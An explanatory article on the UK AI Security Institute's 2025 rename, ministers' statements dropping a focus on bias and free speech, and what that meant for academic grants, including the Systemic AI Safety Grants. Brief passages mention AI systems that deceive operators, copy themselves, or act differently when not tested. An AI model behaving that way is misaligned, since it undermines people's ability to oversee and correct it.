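# How the UK AI Security Institute rename changed fundable topics for academics

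## How the institute paid for university research before 2025

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test advanced AI systems, often before release, and tell ministers what risks they find. It also pays outside researchers, including academics, to study those risks. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This raised the question of whether a source of grants had just closed to academics who work on those subjects, or had never really been open to them.

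### Origins, home and budget

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute on 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, ended. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team Sunak had announced that April, which started with £100 million. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" for Britain and the rest of the world when AI advanced faster than expected or in unexpected ways. Its work was to test advanced systems, do and support basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute is not a regulator and has no say over whether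 a company releases a model.

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funded it and was still in charge of it at the time of the rename. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, announced that it would take over the institute and that other ministries would take over DSIT's work (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The handover appears incomplete. The Cabinet Office was already publishing news about the institute's leadership in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). But when the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, the web page's footer still listed the institute under DSIT.

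When the institute was founded, the government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) later set this funding at £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, equal to two years of the planned budget. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Budget of 28 October 2026 included the money, alongside larger sums for biosecurity and new units for cyber defence.

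Very little of this budget is grant money. It also pays for more than 100 technical staff. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at "more than £15 million" but doesn't specify which year or years that covers. In places it writes of "mobilizing" that sum, which could include contributions from partners.

The main public source of research money in Britain is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Computer scientists mostly apply to one of its research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives UKRI's share of DSIT's money as £38.6 billion over the four years from 2026/27, about 160 times what DSIT had planned for the institute over the same years. Academics may therefore still find a much bigger funder for a topic that the institute drops. But if UKRI neglects a topic, research on it may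 depend on the institute much more than the institute's size would suggest.

### What the founders promised on bias

The institute's founders promised to study social harms. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said before the summit that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated the promise and described the most extreme danger as humanity losing control of AI completely.

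In the founding paper, officials turned the promise into a plan for testing. They named four areas that early tests would probably cover:

- capabilities that help people do harm, such as assistance with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- societal impacts, which included biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, and effects on democracy
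- the strength of safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from misusing or attacking a system
- loss of control, for instance a system that can deceive its operators or copy itself

Some of the institute's possible research projects also addressed bias. One idea was a set of techniques for finding bias in training data. Another was a way to reduce the "filter bubble" effect of personalised assistants, which is their tendency to show people only what they already agree with.

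The same paper defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to individuals, groups or whole nations, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, software that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group is a safety problem but not a security problem, and a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen isn't a security problem either. The 2025 meaning of "security" must have been broader than this 2023 definition, so readers can't infer the institute's new range of topics from its new name.

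The promise on bias may also have been weaker than it sounded. In its introduction to the 2023 summit, the UK government said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination. That decision concerned the summit's agenda and did not bind the institute, but the institute's founding paper set out a similar approach. The institute was to concentrate on research that nobody else in universities or industry could or would take on. For tests of societal impact, it was to build on the work of others, including the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two research programmes on responsible AI called BRAID and Responsible AI UK. Since many people were already studying bias, the institute had grounds under its own rule to leave much of the subject to them.

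### What the institute did in its first year

The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations by February 2024. In a progress report from about the same time, it said it had begun testing advanced systems for potentially harmful capabilities before their release.

In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced its first grant programme in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). The institute wrote that it had so far focused on how AI models themselves could be misused or cause inadvertent harm. "Inadvertent harm" could include bias, such as a model giving women worse career advice than men. By this description, the institute looked mainly at models and relied mainly on its own staff. The new grants were meant to extend its work to the systems and infrastructure in which models operate.

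Until that programme, university researchers had no open competition through which to apply to the institute for a grant, on bias or any other topic. Bias was on a list of things that civil servants intended to test, but its inclusion did not fund any university research posts. The rename came less than nine months after the notice of 22 May 2024. If the institute ever made funding available to fairness researchers and then withdrew it, the funding must have first become available in that period.

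### Four research communities

The groups below might have wanted research funding from the institute, and one person may belong to several of them.

Fairness researchers study whether AI systems treat groups of people unequally, why, and how to correct it. In a typical project, they test whether a model ranks equally qualified job applicants lower if their names suggest a particular ethnic background, and look for the part of the training data that produces any gap.

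Free-speech research covers political slant in AI systems and content moderation, which is the removal or demotion of online posts. A researcher might test whether a chatbot summarises rival parties' tax policies with equal accuracy and neutrality. The field overlaps with fairness research. For example, both fields would study whether an automated moderator removes lawful posts more often when they are written in a minority dialect.

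Sociotechnical researchers study an AI system together with the people, workplaces and institutions that use it. For example, they might ask whether hospital nurses who are given a tool that ranks patients by urgency still catch the cases it gets wrong. The answer depends on staffing and training at least as much as on the model. The founding paper used the word "sociotechnical" freely, and gave measuring bias as an example of work that needs more than technical expertise.

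Alignment research is about making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human oversight. The institute summarises the question as how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how to improve this. Researchers might study whether a model that behaves well during a test behaves the same way when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Of the four communities, alignment researchers had the least to fear from a turn towards security, because loss of control had been among the institute's concerns from the start.

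### How the money reaches a university

Grants are the most familiar of three channels. The institute invites proposals, academics design their own projects, and the winners' universities receive the money. The institute also commissions work, deciding what it wants to know and paying a team to find out. Third, academics can join the staff for a while, on secondment or in a post shared with a university. When the government thanked companies and civil society organisations in the founding paper for offering to second people, it did not mention universities, but academics came too. The institute's research director, Chris Summerfield, is an Oxford neuroscientist.

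These channels differ in who picks the research question. The institute picks it for commissioned work, and secondees work largely on the institute's programme. Only grants let academics propose topics that nobody in government had thought of, so any change in what academics can get money to study should appear first in the grants.

Ministers set a public body's remit, which is what they tell it to work on. The institute's founding paper is one such remit. The secretary of state presented it to Parliament, and it left the institute free to adjust its activities within its overall mission. Officials then turn some part of the remit into a call, a published invitation to apply for grants. The call states its scope, which is the set of topics it accepts, and the rules on who may apply and for how much. Researchers read the scope to decide whether to apply. Staff usually reject ineligible or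 off-topic proposals before any expert reads them closely.

At UKRI, outside academics usually assess each proposal, a panel ranks the proposals, and the council funds from the top of the ranking until the money runs out. Under a long-standing convention, the Haldane principle, ministers stay out of the choice between individual projects. The institute had no such separation built in, because it was part of a ministry. In its May 2024 notice, it named UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute as partners but did not say who would score the proposals, or whether independent academics or its own officials would make the final choice.

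### Remit, scope and awards

The rename could have changed the institute's remit, the scope of its calls or its awards, and a change in one does not guarantee a change in the others. Ministers can drop the topic of bias from the remit while officials keep writing calls broad enough to include it. Reviewers can become less receptive to certain proposals while the wording of the scope stays the same, in which case the change will be visible only in the list of winners. But that list can also change because researchers heard the announcement, assumed they were no longer welcome and never applied. Outsiders cannot tell from the list whether reviewers rejected a topic or nobody proposed it.

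The rename could not have changed the scope of funding calls that closed before 14 February 2025, but it could have influenced awards that the institute had not yet made. Calls written after that date are better evidence of a change in scope, if there is an earlier call on a similar topic to compare them with.

Academics mainly need to know whether a topic has a route to public money, which here means an open call under which they can propose that topic as the main question, not as a side issue. Suppose a call invites projects on how hospitals cope when AI tools fail. An applicant may be able to add a few months' work on whether the failures mostly affect older patients. That work is useful, but it doesn't make the call a route for fairness research. The call would be a route if a project mainly about the unequal failures and their causes were still within scope.

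To show that the rename stopped academics from getting funding for a topic, one has to find a funding route that was open before February 2025 and closed afterwards, and then show that it would have stayed open under the old name. The same test applies to every programme from before or after the rename, whether the institute or another public funder ran it.

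## The February 2025 announcement on bias and free speech

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department, DSIT, issued a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He also wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Academics who wanted to know what had happened to bias research had to rely on these three texts and the Munich speech, and Kyle's account of the change varied between them.

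### The weeks before Munich

In January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had released the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growing the British AI industry. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, described it as a plan that put innovation first and made little mention of safety. A year later, Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, carried a speech in which a peer said the plan had also recommended strengthening the institute in a way that would not impede growth.

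The AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, took place in Paris in the same week as Kyle's speech. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. A British spokesperson, quoted in the Law Gazette, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. The US government gave no official reason, though Vance attacked overly cautious regulation in his speech.

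On 11 February, while the summit was still in session, an MP on Onwurah's committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether Donald Trump's repeal of his predecessor's order on AI had affected the institute's partnership with its American counterpart. Vallance replied that the institute was "going ahead exactly as it always has", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He also said that a planned AI bill would put the institute on a statutory footing. No legislation had created the institute, a weakness that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also points out, so Kyle could redirect it with a speech. If Parliament had already passed such a bill, the law might have defined the institute's purpose, and changing that purpose might have needed a vote.

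### Three wordings

On the points that matter most to a researcher, Kyle and his officials wrote the following.

| | Press release, 14 February (UK government) | Written statement, 24 February (UK Parliament) | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February (Kyle (2025)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | Judging what is biased or discriminatory, and free speech, are not what its work is centred on | It "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" |
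| Meaning of the new name | The work "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The name better reflects priorities the team has "always focussed on" | The name brings Britain "into line with public expectations" |
| Who deals with bias instead | Nobody named | DSIT, through other programmes | DSIT, through other programmes |
| Risks from AI models themselves, without a human attacker | Not mentioned | Included | Included |

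The press release seems to contradict itself, because Kyle promised in it that the work would not change, while his officials wrote of a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute. Both can be true if the staff had never done much on bias, which is more or less what Kyle told Parliament ten days later. "Will not focus" in the press release refers to the future, while "doesn't centre on" in his statement to Parliament describes the present, and "always focussed" extends that description back to 2023. Kyle does not seem to have softened his position after criticism, since he used the harder wording again in his letter to Onwurah on the same day as the statement.

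The written statement also rules out less than the press release and the letter do. It rules out deciding what counts as bias, which would mean settling a dispute about values. Kyle's reason, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". Taken literally, his objection leaves room for measurement. A researcher can measure whether a model ranks equally qualified applicants differently by ethnic group without settling that dispute, by taking the standard of fairness from equality law. The wording of the press release and the letter makes bias a low priority however scientists approach it. Even so, an organisation can do some work on a subject it does not focus on, and an academic could reasonably have hoped to study bias as a side issue within a larger project.

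In both texts of 24 February, Kyle said DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and trustworthy. He told Onwurah that "those matters", meaning both bias and freedom of speech, were being dealt with. But the challenge was about bias and discrimination, and he described the assurance work only as a way to adopt AI safely and responsibly. Researchers who study political slant or the removal of lawful posts could not tell from his letter where in government to take their questions.

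### What Kyle added and what he kept

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team inside the institute, working jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also promised closer work with three bodies:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research
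- the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security

It is less clear how much of this was new. In the press release, officials wrote that the institute "will" partner with the defence laboratory. But Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government and that its scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory, so the defence link may well predate the announcement.

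Kyle said in Munich that he had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they are available to download. He said this soon after mentioning the surprise that the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused. The press release does not include this instruction. It also announces an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services, which a separate government team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated.

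Officials also left loss of human control out of the press release, which misled Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, into concluding that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". In Munich, however, Kyle said that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In the statement and the letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves. Ministers still held this position in December 2025, when Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, described the institute's role as building evidence on such risks, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Alignment researchers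 therefore had little to worry about, though the press release alone did not make that clear.

Kyle chose which topics to keep by how serious he considered the risks, but he did not explain how he had ranked them. He can't have been applying the ordinary meaning of "security". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observes that the word often implies an adversary, but neither a model that escapes its operators' control nor a biased hiring tool needs a human attacker, and Kyle kept the first and set aside the second.

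### Rival readings of the rename

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, presented the change as a new label for existing priorities. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said in the press release. He had an obvious interest in claiming continuity, but some outsiders without that interest agreed with him. Bhatti wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". She disliked that focus and wanted ministers to turn the institute into a centre for good practice in using AI. Vallance's remark to the committee three days before the rename also fits Hogarth's account.

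The weak point in Hogarth's account is the word "always". The founding paper included bias in its testing plans. Meyer pointed out that the institute had even invited grant applications on how AI could reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services use it. Hogarth's account is probably a fair description of what most of his staff did, but it fits less well with what the government promised in 2023 or with the outside research the institute had offered to fund.

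The Ada Lovelace Institute works to make data and AI serve the public. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called the change a "significant narrowing of focus", according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He argued that the government had committed to tackling a range of social harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was now unclear whether any plan for them remained. He also rejected the claim, which Kyle would soon make in his letter, that the public wanted the change. Neither man cited a survey. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn people against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the same newspaper that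 the move was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Birtwistle was right that ministers had withdrawn Sunak's promise on bias, but some critics described a wider exclusion than Kyle had announced. Birtwistle said that ministers had cut out "any attention to bias", and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts "broader societal harms" among the exclusions. Kyle had named only bias and freedom of speech, though in the letter he added the words "issues such as". He had not ruled out research on jobs, manipulation, or hospitals' dependence on AI. This matters to sociotechnical researchers because they could drop the word "bias" from many of their projects and keep most of the work.

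Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, focused more on the defence partnership. She thought it signalled that the government was moving towards using advanced AI in the armed forces and security services. She wrote that such models are vulnerable to cyber attack and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the hint that the AI Security Institute might investigate these dangers, but feared it would examine military systems superficially and then approve them before they were ready.

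Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the technical argument behind this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In safety engineering, assessors ask whether a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against set requirements. AI evaluators often test a model's general capabilities instead, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such results can't show that the model is fit to help select a military target. They cite the renamed institute as one of the bodies taking this approach.

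The argument about testing is serious, but it is weak evidence of what Kyle intended. In his letter, he described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A team could do that purely to find out whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a nerve agent. None of the three texts gives the institute the job of approving AI for the armed forces.

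Many journalists linked the rename to American influence. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to align with the United States, and Meyer wrote of Britain "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The main evidence is the timing, since Vance's speech, the refusal to sign and the rename all fell within a week. On the day of Kyle's statement to Parliament, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) cited Labour sources who said that ministers had delayed the AI bill because of Trump. Jackson later reported that Onwurah's committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name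 in June 2025.

The wording offers two further clues. Before the announcement, Kyle gave Axios a statement that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". That line went to American outlets but does not appear in the press release on the government's website or the published text of the speech. Kyle also specifically ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, which the founders had not listed among the institute's four areas of testing. Ruling out something the institute had never planned to do suggests that somebody was worried it might do so.

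Still, no official has said that the rename was for Washington's benefit, and the Guardian's sources were talking about the bill rather than the rename. Kyle's warning about catastrophic loss of control also fit poorly with what Vance had asked for in Paris. Kyle promised to scrutinise models from every country, including American ones, though he softened this by praising US companies and insisting that the tests were no "barrier to market access". Ministers may have chosen the timing and wording with Washington in mind and still believed, as Hogarth did, that the work was staying the same. A diplomatic motive would explain why Kyle spoke as he did, so it is compatible with any of the other readings, which concern what the institute would do.

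### What officials still had to decide

None of the three texts mentions grants. Kyle did not bar any topic from future calls or withdraw any award. When he told Parliament what the institute worked on, he was describing "the team at AISI", meaning its own staff, not university researchers with grants. Academics considering a proposal about bias still could not tell whether it would be in scope, because officials had yet to turn Kyle's statements into the terms of a call and could interpret them strictly or loosely. A government spokesperson nevertheless told SC UK, a cyber security publication, that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear".

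Their later calls are therefore the best test of who was right. If Hogarth was right, calls from after February 2025 should be open to much the same topics as earlier ones, whatever their titles. If the Ada Lovelace Institute was right, a subject named in an earlier call, such as bias in software for emergency services, should be missing from later calls on similar themes or be listed as an exclusion. An exclusion would be much stronger evidence than an omission, since nobody would expect a call about cyber attacks to mention bias.

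AI Now's reading would gain support if the institute began paying academics to assess AI for use by soldiers or intelligence officers, especially if the defence bodies chose the questions. Grants for stopping criminals and hostile states from misusing AI would be weak evidence for it, because the institute had planned such work since 2023. Washington's influence would be the hardest to detect. Words like "bias" and "inclusion" might vanish from the calls while similar projects still won funding under other descriptions, but cautious applicants could produce that pattern even if ministers did nothing. Calls for research on keeping AI under human control can't help choose between the four readings, because Kyle had kept that subject in and all four allow for it.

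## The Systemic AI Safety Grants of 2024 and 2025

The institute's first grant programme spanned the rename. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, eleven weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, and officials announced the winners on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after it. Applicants had no warning that ministers were about to rule out a focus on bias. The programme is therefore the best record of what the institute would consider paying academics to study under its old name.

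### A wider remit

Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the grants would "broaden the Institute's remit" to the new field of systemic AI safety. Researchers in this field try to protect societal systems and infrastructure from risks that arise when people use AI. Officials gave the example of a project on how to stop fake images spreading across social media platforms, as distinct from work on changing the AI models that generate them. Shahar Avin, a researcher on secondment from an existential risk research centre, was to lead the programme with Summerfield.

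Labour won the general election that July and kept the programme. Kyle opened the call on 15 October 2024, saying in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that he wanted to speed up AI adoption and that public trust was central to doing so. Conservative and Labour ministers advertised the grants in much the same way, with deepfakes and cyber attacks as the leading examples. Neither press release mentions bias, and neither does the launch post on the AI Security Institute's website. Ministers were therefore already leaving bias out of their public account of the grants four months before they renamed the institute, although it still appeared in a document that few people except applicants would have read.

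### What applicants could propose

*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's answers to common questions, described the scope as "deliberately broad". The grants covered significant new risks to the economy, to critical national infrastructure, and to sectors including education, media, law and health. Applicants could study a societal system's vulnerability to AI, collect data that would help people respond, or test a way to make the system more resilient. The institute said explicitly that it would fund sociotechnical research, and one of its aims was to find research groups it had overlooked or underestimated.

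Researchers in any field and at any career stage could apply if the project lead worked for an eligible British organisation. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first. Winners would own whatever they invented but had to publicise their findings and release any software under an open-source licence.

Two limits unrelated to bias as a subject mattered a good deal to fairness researchers. The first was the line between systems and models. Officials illustrated it with research on misinformation. A training method that made a model's answers more factual was out of scope, while work on helping people trust legitimate digital content was in scope. By the same logic, a method for removing ethnic bias from a model that ranks job applicants would have been out of scope. A study of how employers use such rankings, and of what checks would catch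 unfair ones, would have had a much better chance of funding. Many computer scientists who work on fairness develop methods for removing bias from models.

The other limit was the focus on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and on problems likely to arise within two to five years. Much of the best-known fairness research is about older and simpler software, such as the formulas banks use to score borrowers. Researchers doing this work would have had to explain what frontier AI changed.

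### Bias in the list of examples

The AI Safety Institute also published a list of topics, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, to guide applicants. It covers ten sectors and five problems that cut across society, such as over-reliance on AI. The list mentions bias under two of the sectors.

In the entry on transport, officials asked whether there were "systemic biases in AI transport systems" that affected urban planning or people's access to services, and how to mitigate them. In the entry on emergency services, they listed the risk that AI would reinforce societal biases, alongside misallocated resources, failures during a crisis and AI-assisted attacks. They suggested more general work there, on how to manage data, train staff and design institutions to prevent failures.

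A few other entries come close to the subject. "Fairness" appears once, as something that better legal software might increase. Officials mentioned unfair pricing in finance and asked how insurers could price continuing harms to particular communities. The word "discrimination" does not appear in the list, nor does freedom of speech. The entry on democracy and media covers manipulation of public opinion and trust in institutions, but not political slant in chatbots or the wrongful removal of lawful posts.

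The grants were a route to public money for some fairness research. The transport entry invited almost exactly the kind of project that would make unequal treatment its main question, such as a study of whether AI planning tools were giving poorer districts worse bus services and how to correct that. Officials also told applicants that the list was not exhaustive and that they should apply with other problems. But fairness researchers who worked on models, or on a sector that officials had not linked to bias, had only this general encouragement to go on, as did free-speech researchers.

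*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the web version of the same list, still includes the lines on bias under a banner with the AI Security Institute's new name. This doesn't show much about policy, since officials had little reason to edit the examples for a call that had already closed, but it does show that nobody systematically deleted the word "bias" from the website.

### From 300 applications to 20

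EPSRC ran the selection with Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation. Donelan had named the Alan Turing Institute as a partner in May, but it was no longer among the partners in October, and it later won one of the grants. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, and the success rates are calculated from them.

| Stage | Who decided | Applications considered | Applications that got through | Success rate |
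|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sift | More than 150 outside reviewers | Over 300 | 82 | About 27% |
| Final choice | The institute, on the advice of an expert panel | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Both stages | | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |

The first-stage reviewers worked for neither UKRI nor the institute. Officials had warned applicants that they might use "partial randomisation", which means choosing some of the shortlist by lottery. They did not mention a lottery when they announced the results, so it is unclear whether they held one.

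Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, chaired the second-stage panel, which judged the shortlisted proposals on merit and potential impact. The panel's outside experts could stop a proposal from reaching the institute, but they only made recommendations. Officials at the institute, which is part of a ministry, chose the winners "in line with the programme's objectives". Their final say is the main difference from an ordinary EPSRC competition.

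Each winner received up to £200,000 for 12 months, enough to employ one or two researchers for the year but not to set up a lasting group. Twenty grants at the maximum would cost £4 million, the amount the government had set aside for the first phase.

### Before or after 14 February

The planned timetable put every decision before the rename. In the AI Safety Institute's notice on the government's grants website, *Systemic Safety Grants*, reviewers would finish sifting applications by mid-December 2024, the panel would meet in early January, the institute would choose the winners by mid-January, and projects would start on 5 February 2025. According to the launch press release, the winners would be known by the end of January.

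Those dates were only plans. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* dates the announcement of the winners to 3 April, eight weeks after the projects were due to start. A delay of that length is common when universities and government lawyers still have contracts to sign, so the institute could have chosen the winners in January. The schedule could also have slipped. The institute has not said when it made its final decision, so officials could still have been choosing, or reconsidering, after Kyle's speech.

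Even then, the rename could have had only a limited effect. At least 218 of the 280 or more unsuccessful applications failed at the first sift, where the institute's own staff had no vote. The rename could have influenced that stage only if the sift had run two months late. Officials could have used Kyle's announcement against a project only when they cut the shortlist from 82 to 20. The deadline was in November, so what ministers said in February cannot have deterred fairness researchers from entering this competition.

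### The twenty awards

The next table lists each award under one heading, based on the main subject of its title or, if the title is vague, on the institute's portfolio summary.

| Topic | Awards | Subjects of the projects |
|---|---|---|
| A single sector | 5 | Language models in clinics; AI in judicial decisions; investment strategies; high-hazard industries; artificial training data for self-driving vehicles |
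| AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | 4 | Agents that work inside a computer's operating system; agents in telecoms; agents that play games against or with each other; cooperation within groups of agents |
| Workers and public bodies | 3 | Skills for people who work with robots and similar machines; workplace defences against AI risks; AI in the public sector |
| Misinformation | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents; AI tools for checking information |
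| Privacy | 2 | Models that work out where a photograph was taken; AI in smart wearable devices |
| Other | 4 | Learning from AI accidents; running models confidentially; how AI should handle hard choices; resilience and accountability |

Someone else sorting the projects would get slightly different numbers. The institute counts the projects on operating systems and telecoms as work on securing infrastructure. However they are sorted, the projects cover a wide range of topics, and much of the work is far from what most people would call security. The three projects on workers and public bodies include training in AI risks for trade union members and a study of how local councils make decisions with AI. Ulster University's project is about judges. Two Oxford researchers proposed to build AI decision-making around "parity", the idea that one option may be neither better than another nor exactly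 as good.

Disciplines are harder to count, because the institute listed universities rather than departments. One workable rule is to call a project sociotechnical if its title refers to people, workplaces, institutions or society, and technical if it refers only to AI systems and their uses. This puts nine projects in each group and leaves two whose titles are too vague to classify. By this measure sociotechnical researchers did well, as the call had promised. Academics in general also did well, with a university named first for 17 of the 20 awards. The exceptions are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) and a company called Newton's Tree.

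### No award with bias in its title

None of the 20 titles contains the words bias, fairness or discrimination, and none mentions freedom of speech. The closest to these topics is a project at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin on "ethically informed" safety in the public sector.

The numbers are weak evidence either way on whether the institute had turned against fairness research before ministers said so. If ten of 300 applications were mainly about bias, and each had the same chance as any other, the odds that none of them would win are about even. With thirty such applications, the chance falls to about one in nine, which would be suspicious but hardly proof. The institute has not said what the unsuccessful applicants proposed, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

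A project's title usually indicates its main question, which determines whether academics could get a subject funded through a call. But it is hard to tell from the title what else the project covers. The Ulster team could spend months on whether an AI system recommends harsher sentences for some groups, and trade union training could well cover biased hiring software. The published results of a few projects give more detail.

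The clearest case is PRIV-LOC, a project on photographs run by the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. In August 2025 its team published *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models that can interpret images. The team removed the location data from photographs and asked each model to guess where they were taken. The best model placed 61% of pictures that resembled social media posts within a kilometre of the right spot. On street scenes from around the world, it got within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models were better at locating people and their surroundings than at the kind of mapping that would help after a disaster.

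They also wrote that precise location could help someone stalk, watch or discriminate against a person. But they measured how accurately models find places, and did not test whether anyone would use this against a particular group or which groups would suffer most. They used "bias" to mean gaps in the models' training images. The project had seemed technical because its title does not mention these risks, but it counts as sociotechnical on a reading of the paper, though not as fairness research. The team also received public funding from EPSRC and Responsible AI UK.

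The Alan Turing Institute's project produced advice for government. Its security research centre told Meta's Oversight Board that it was using one of the systemic safety grants to study AI-enabled "information threats", and that its report would cover the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*). In the report, published in February 2026, the researchers said existing crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of AI-driven falsehoods, and wanted clear rules for how officials should respond (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They also called on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine AI's role in fake news after major incidents (The Independent, *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*).

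This project is more relevant to fairness and speech than its title suggests. A related article in the magazine Intersec (2026) uses the aftermath of a car-ramming at Liverpool's football victory parade in 2025, when people speculated that the suspect was an immigrant, as its example of fake accounts at work. Such rumours are likely to harm minorities, and any rule for how officials respond to falsehoods in a crisis affects what people can post. The researchers nevertheless treated both issues as part of a public order problem. A free-speech researcher might instead have asked how often emergency measures remove posts that turn out to be true.

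The leads of the other misinformation project, at Oxford, McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada, co-authored *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a large dataset for judging how credible websites are. The dataset fits the aim of their grant, but its connection to the grant is inferred from the names and the subject. The researchers mapped the links between more than 40 million websites a month and trained models to predict a credibility score from the links and the text on the pages. Their best model cut the average error from 0.162 to 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simpler test, which sorted sites into credible and not credible, accuracy rose from 56% to 85%.

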